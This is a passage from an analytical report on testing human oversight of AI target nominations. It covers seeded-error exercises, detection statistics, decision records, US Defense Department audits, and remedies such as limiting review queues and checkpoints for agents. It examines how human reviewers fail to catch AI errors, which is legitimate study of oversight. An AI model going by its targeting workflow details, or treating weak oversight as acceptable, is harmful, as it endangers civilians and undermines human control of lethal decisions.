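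A score doesn't tell the commander what to repair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people search for cues that something is wrong. It separates whether the cue was available, whether the person noticed it, and how they interpreted it. For targeting it makes sense to add whether the person acted on the doubt. Applied to Team A's 15 misses, with invented numbers, the analysis might look like this:

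| What went wrong | Example | Misses | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue never reached the reviewer | The picture of pipes by the barn was in another database | 6 | Connect the databases |
| The reviewer didn't notice it | The picture was on the second page, unopened | 5 | Move it to the first page or shorten the queue |
| The reviewer explained it away | "The pipes are probably camouflage" | 3 | Train on rigs and launchers side by side |
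| The reviewer had doubts but approved | The commander was waiting | 1 | Protect refusals |

More training would not have helped in the six cases in the top row. System logs can show whether a reviewer opened the picture, but the assessor has to ask the reviewer how they interpreted it. The assessor should ask before revealing the answers, because people who have just learned that the truck was a rig tend to remember having doubted it.

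### Changing the arrangement and testing again

The next round should use new cases, because people remember old ones, and ideally change only one thing. If the file now always includes last month's picture and Team A catches 52 of 60 seeded errors, up from 45, its detection rate has risen from 75% to 87%, but chance alone could explain the increase. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 26. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12-point improvement, the assessor would need about 180 seeded errors in each round.

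A higher catch rate can also come from a team that has merely become more suspicious. Signal detection theory has a measure, written *d′*, that separates discernment from willingness to refuse:

> d′ = z(c) − z(f)

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Team A's score is 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3, and Team B's is about zero. Imagine that after a stern lecture Team A catches 90% of errors but refuses 15% of sound nominations. Its *d′* is still 2.3. The team is more suspicious but no more discerning. (The measure assumes that the evidence for sound and wrong nominations follows two bell curves of equal width, so it is a rough guide.)

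The commander should set the pass mark before seeing any results. The mark may have to differ by type of error, because missing a hospital is worse than missing a duplicate entry. A high mark takes many test cases to verify. Even a team that catches every protected-site error would need 35 cases to put the whole 95% confidence interval for its catch rate above 90%.

### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

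To find the cause of a miss, assessors and investigators need a record of what happened. The record must include seven things.

| Record | What to keep | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version, settings and display threshold; for an agent, its searches and memory | Whether the same input would produce the same output again |
| Data shown | The page exactly as the approver saw it, and what was one click away | Whether the analyst's "probable" reached the approver |
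| Confidence | The raw score, any measured success rate, and the analyst's own estimate | How sure anyone had reason to be |
| Time spent | When each item was open, and how many others were waiting | Whether a real check was possible |
| Reasons | A short reason for every approval and every refusal | What the approver relied on |
| Dissent | Each objection, who made it and who answered it | Whether someone had spotted the problem |
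| Outcome | What the object turned out to be and how anyone knows, or "unknown" | Whether the decision was right |

The ICO advises organisations to log what reviewers did to challenge or override an automated decision, and what they considered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that someone should audit a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. Requiring reasons for both is also sensible because approving would always be less work if only refusals needed a written explanation.

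Records have limits, because a page may stay open for ten minutes while the approver is on the telephone, and a box for reasons soon fills up with phrases like "consistent with intelligence". A force can test its records by giving twenty of them to an officer who wasn't there and asking that officer to work out from them who knew about the drilling rig, and when. Central Command would have failed such a test for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, because it could not say whether AI had played any part.

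### Why real strikes teach so little

Exercises are necessary largely because war provides poor feedback. Suppose a force strikes all 528 targets that Team A approved, 15 of which are wrong, and investigators establish the truth about 53 of them, chosen at random. They should expect to find one or two errors, with about a one in five chance of finding none. They would probably find about five among Team B's approvals. Investigators in the field could easily miss a difference between the teams that was obvious in the exercise.

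Real investigators tend to hear of a mistake when a family or a journalist complains, which is more likely in a town than on an empty road, so they don't get a random sample. They learn even less about refusals, because a truck that isn't struck drives away. A force therefore sees a few of its wrong approvals and almost none of its wrong refusals. It could get a better picture by following up random samples of approvals and refusals. For example, it could keep a drone over some of the refused trucks and have damage assessors report what an object was as well as whether it was destroyed.

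The United States had begun to build part of a system for learning from such mistakes. DoD OIG (2026), an evaluation that the Pentagon's inspector general issued on 13 May, examined a plan from August 2022 for reducing and responding to civilian harm. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon's components had not fully implemented any of the objectives by then, although most had been more than half finished in February 2025. (The main text counts seven as mostly complete at that point, while the appendix lists six.)

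That same month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed major cuts to the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision on them by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs. The Army stopped funding a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to enter use on 1 October 2025. User testing had also found the database unusable.

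The Army also halted its training course for red teams, which it had restarted only in August 2023. Red teams are independent groups that look for flaws in a plan, including mistaken target identification, so their members would be good people to write seeded errors. The Joint Staff blamed a lack of funds for the halt and said it was exploring replacement training with the University at Albany.

DoD OIG also found that the Joint Staff had not standardised the confidence levels that commanders need before they can treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff objected that the plan had asked only for standard terminology in doctrine, and it seems to be right about the plan's wording. But without an agreed level, an assessor scoring a test can't say whether approving a target described as "probably a launcher" is an error. DoD OIG's separate advisory, *The DoD Should Standardize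 Terminology for Targeting*, covers the problem, but the final version is classified.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, only partly agreed with the evaluation. He argued that the department was complying with the law because it had appointed the required senior official and its civilian-protection centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general disagreed and left both recommendations open. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands had warned the inspectors that the cuts also carried military risks, since a misidentified target wastes munitions.

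Others thought the evaluation was too mild. The Intercept (2026) quotes the centre's former chief of harm assessments, who called it a "whitewash". Just Security notes concerns about the new inspector general's political independence, but it also says that many of the findings match earlier research by CIVIC, a civilian-protection group. The evaluation is unflattering to the department, so any political pressure is more likely to have softened its findings than to have led to fabricated ones.

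The consequences were visible the day the evaluation became public. The Intercept reports that the top US commander overseeing the Iran war said that day that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

### What the auditors measured

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the broadest recent review of how the Pentagon oversees AI. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Its chief AI office oversees responsible use, but the services and agencies have to carry it out. In August 2025 the department moved that office down a level, so its head no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary.

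In 2022 the Pentagon listed 64 tasks for putting its responsible-AI principles into practice, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help the services solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials from four parts of the department told auditors that during the gap they had faced difficulties that collaboration might have eased.

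Some findings from the survey of ten projects were more encouraging. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials on seven projects expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and that nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to. But officials answered the survey in summer 2025, before the January 2026 strategy under which the department is to become an "AI-first" force.

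These findings concern staffing, meetings, requirements and procedures. They matter because an office with three people can't test much. But none of the reported figures measures how many errors a reviewer catches, and an organisation with a well-run oversight body could still employ Team B. The January strategy also directs the department to measure how new AI tools affect the mission. The department could follow that instruction by measuring either errors caught per 100 or targets processed per hour.

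The Pentagon accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It had carried out neither by 22 October, according to an NPR story published by KJZZ.

Neither the supplier nor anyone responsible for the unit's output should run a seeded-error test. The Pentagon has an independent office for testing weapons, but it is stretched. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) says that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying new equipment.

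### Comparing the remedies

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rightly describes the standard ways to improve human review as "known", but the evidence that they work is uneven, and none of it comes from a trial with targeting staff.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the nominations each approver receives | Fewer strikes or more staff | Strong arithmetic, no trial |
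| Independent second review | A second full check | Good in theory if the reviewers' errors are unrelated |
| Judgment before seeing the AI's answer | Extra minutes per case; impossible for incoming missiles | Some laboratory support, mostly from novices |
| Protected refusal | Little money, but commanders must tolerate delay | Civilian cases of harm without it; no trial of the cure |
| Limits set in advance on place, time and target type | Lawful targets outside the limits escape | Long use in air defence, including failures |

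Limiting the number of nominations is probably the best first step. The workload calculation showed that careful approvers achieve little when most nominations go unchecked, and a limit needs no new technology.

A second review takes more time than the first for each error it catches. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, Team A spends 200 hours on its 600 nominations and catches 45 errors, or one every four and a half hours. An equally good second team that independently checks the 528 approvals would spend another 176 hours and catch about 11 of the remaining 15 errors, or one every 16 hours. It would also refuse about 26 more sound nominations. If the second team is less careful because it can see that the first has approved, and catches only a fifth of the remaining errors, it would spend about 59 hours on each one it catches. That may still be worthwhile for a strike on a person, but it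 is a poor use of staff for a strike on an empty bunker.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made the decision in steps, usually answering once before they saw the AI's advice and again afterward. Researchers use this order mainly to measure whether the advice has any effect, so most of these experiments can't show that answering first improves decisions. The display experiments suggest a modest benefit at best.

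The case for protecting refusals rests mostly on examples where they were not protected. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. It also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a biased system and others from a system designed to be fair. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests first, even when nobody had stated them.

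A written promise not to punish refusals may therefore achieve little if everyone knows what the commander wants. To measure the effect of this pressure, an assessor can run half of the cases with a message from the commander asking why the queue is so slow, then compare catch rates between the two halves.

Limits set in advance are the easiest remedy to check. The assessor submits a target nomination just outside the permitted area or hours to see whether the software blocks it, then finds out who can widen the limit and whether anyone else must agree. However, a badly drawn limit causes the same error every time the software applies it, as happened with the Patriot missile system's overly broad description of an anti-radiation missile.

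The choice of system also affects how much human review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At those rates, 600 nominations would require about 235 reviews with the first system and 178 with the second. A reliability of 76% would be far too low for strikes, but the comparison gives buyers good reason to ask how much review a system needs as well as how accurate it is.

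### Redesigning oversight or slowing down

The case for redesign starts from urgent decisions. If staff spend 20 minutes checking a launcher, it may kill their soldiers in the meantime, and an enemy with faster software can act sooner. Hegseth made the argument more bluntly in January, saying the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR.

Apart from any problem of haste, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs, and that nobody can list every sequence of actions to test beforehand. People would therefore have to supervise the agent while it works. In targeting, the agent could stop and ask a person to decide whenever it was about to discard a source or accept a weaker match. This would put human judgment where the evidence is selected, which a final approval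 can't do. But it would also create more decisions per nomination, and a checkpoint is no better than a summary page if the reviewer spends only four seconds on it.

Supporters of slowing down can answer that most of the time pressure is self-imposed. The school in Minab, for example, was at a fixed site, and the deadline came from the plan for the opening attack. Slowing down is also easy to reverse if it does too much harm. EDPS warns that organisations can come to treat human reviewers as a safety net that justifies deploying a defective system, and a redesign that assumes people will keep up could be used to justify the same thing. But if review is slower, some launchers will leave before anyone has checked them, and some of those will fire.

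Assessors can use seeded errors to measure part of what is in dispute. Suppose Team A catches 45 of the 60 errors with 20 minutes for each case but only 24 with four minutes. At the faster pace it misses 21 more errors in 600 nominations, and the commander can weigh that against the number of launchers likely to escape in the extra 16 minutes. If a redesigned process allows the team to catch 45 errors at four minutes per case without refusing more sound nominations, there is little reason to slow down. Nobody appears to have published such a result. Until someone does, a force should use the slower pace for fixed sites and for people nominated from behavioural data, because waiting usually does it less harm in those cases. Missile defence is too fast for a comparison with a slower pace, so the assessor should test the settings and the people who choose them before anyone switches the system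 on.
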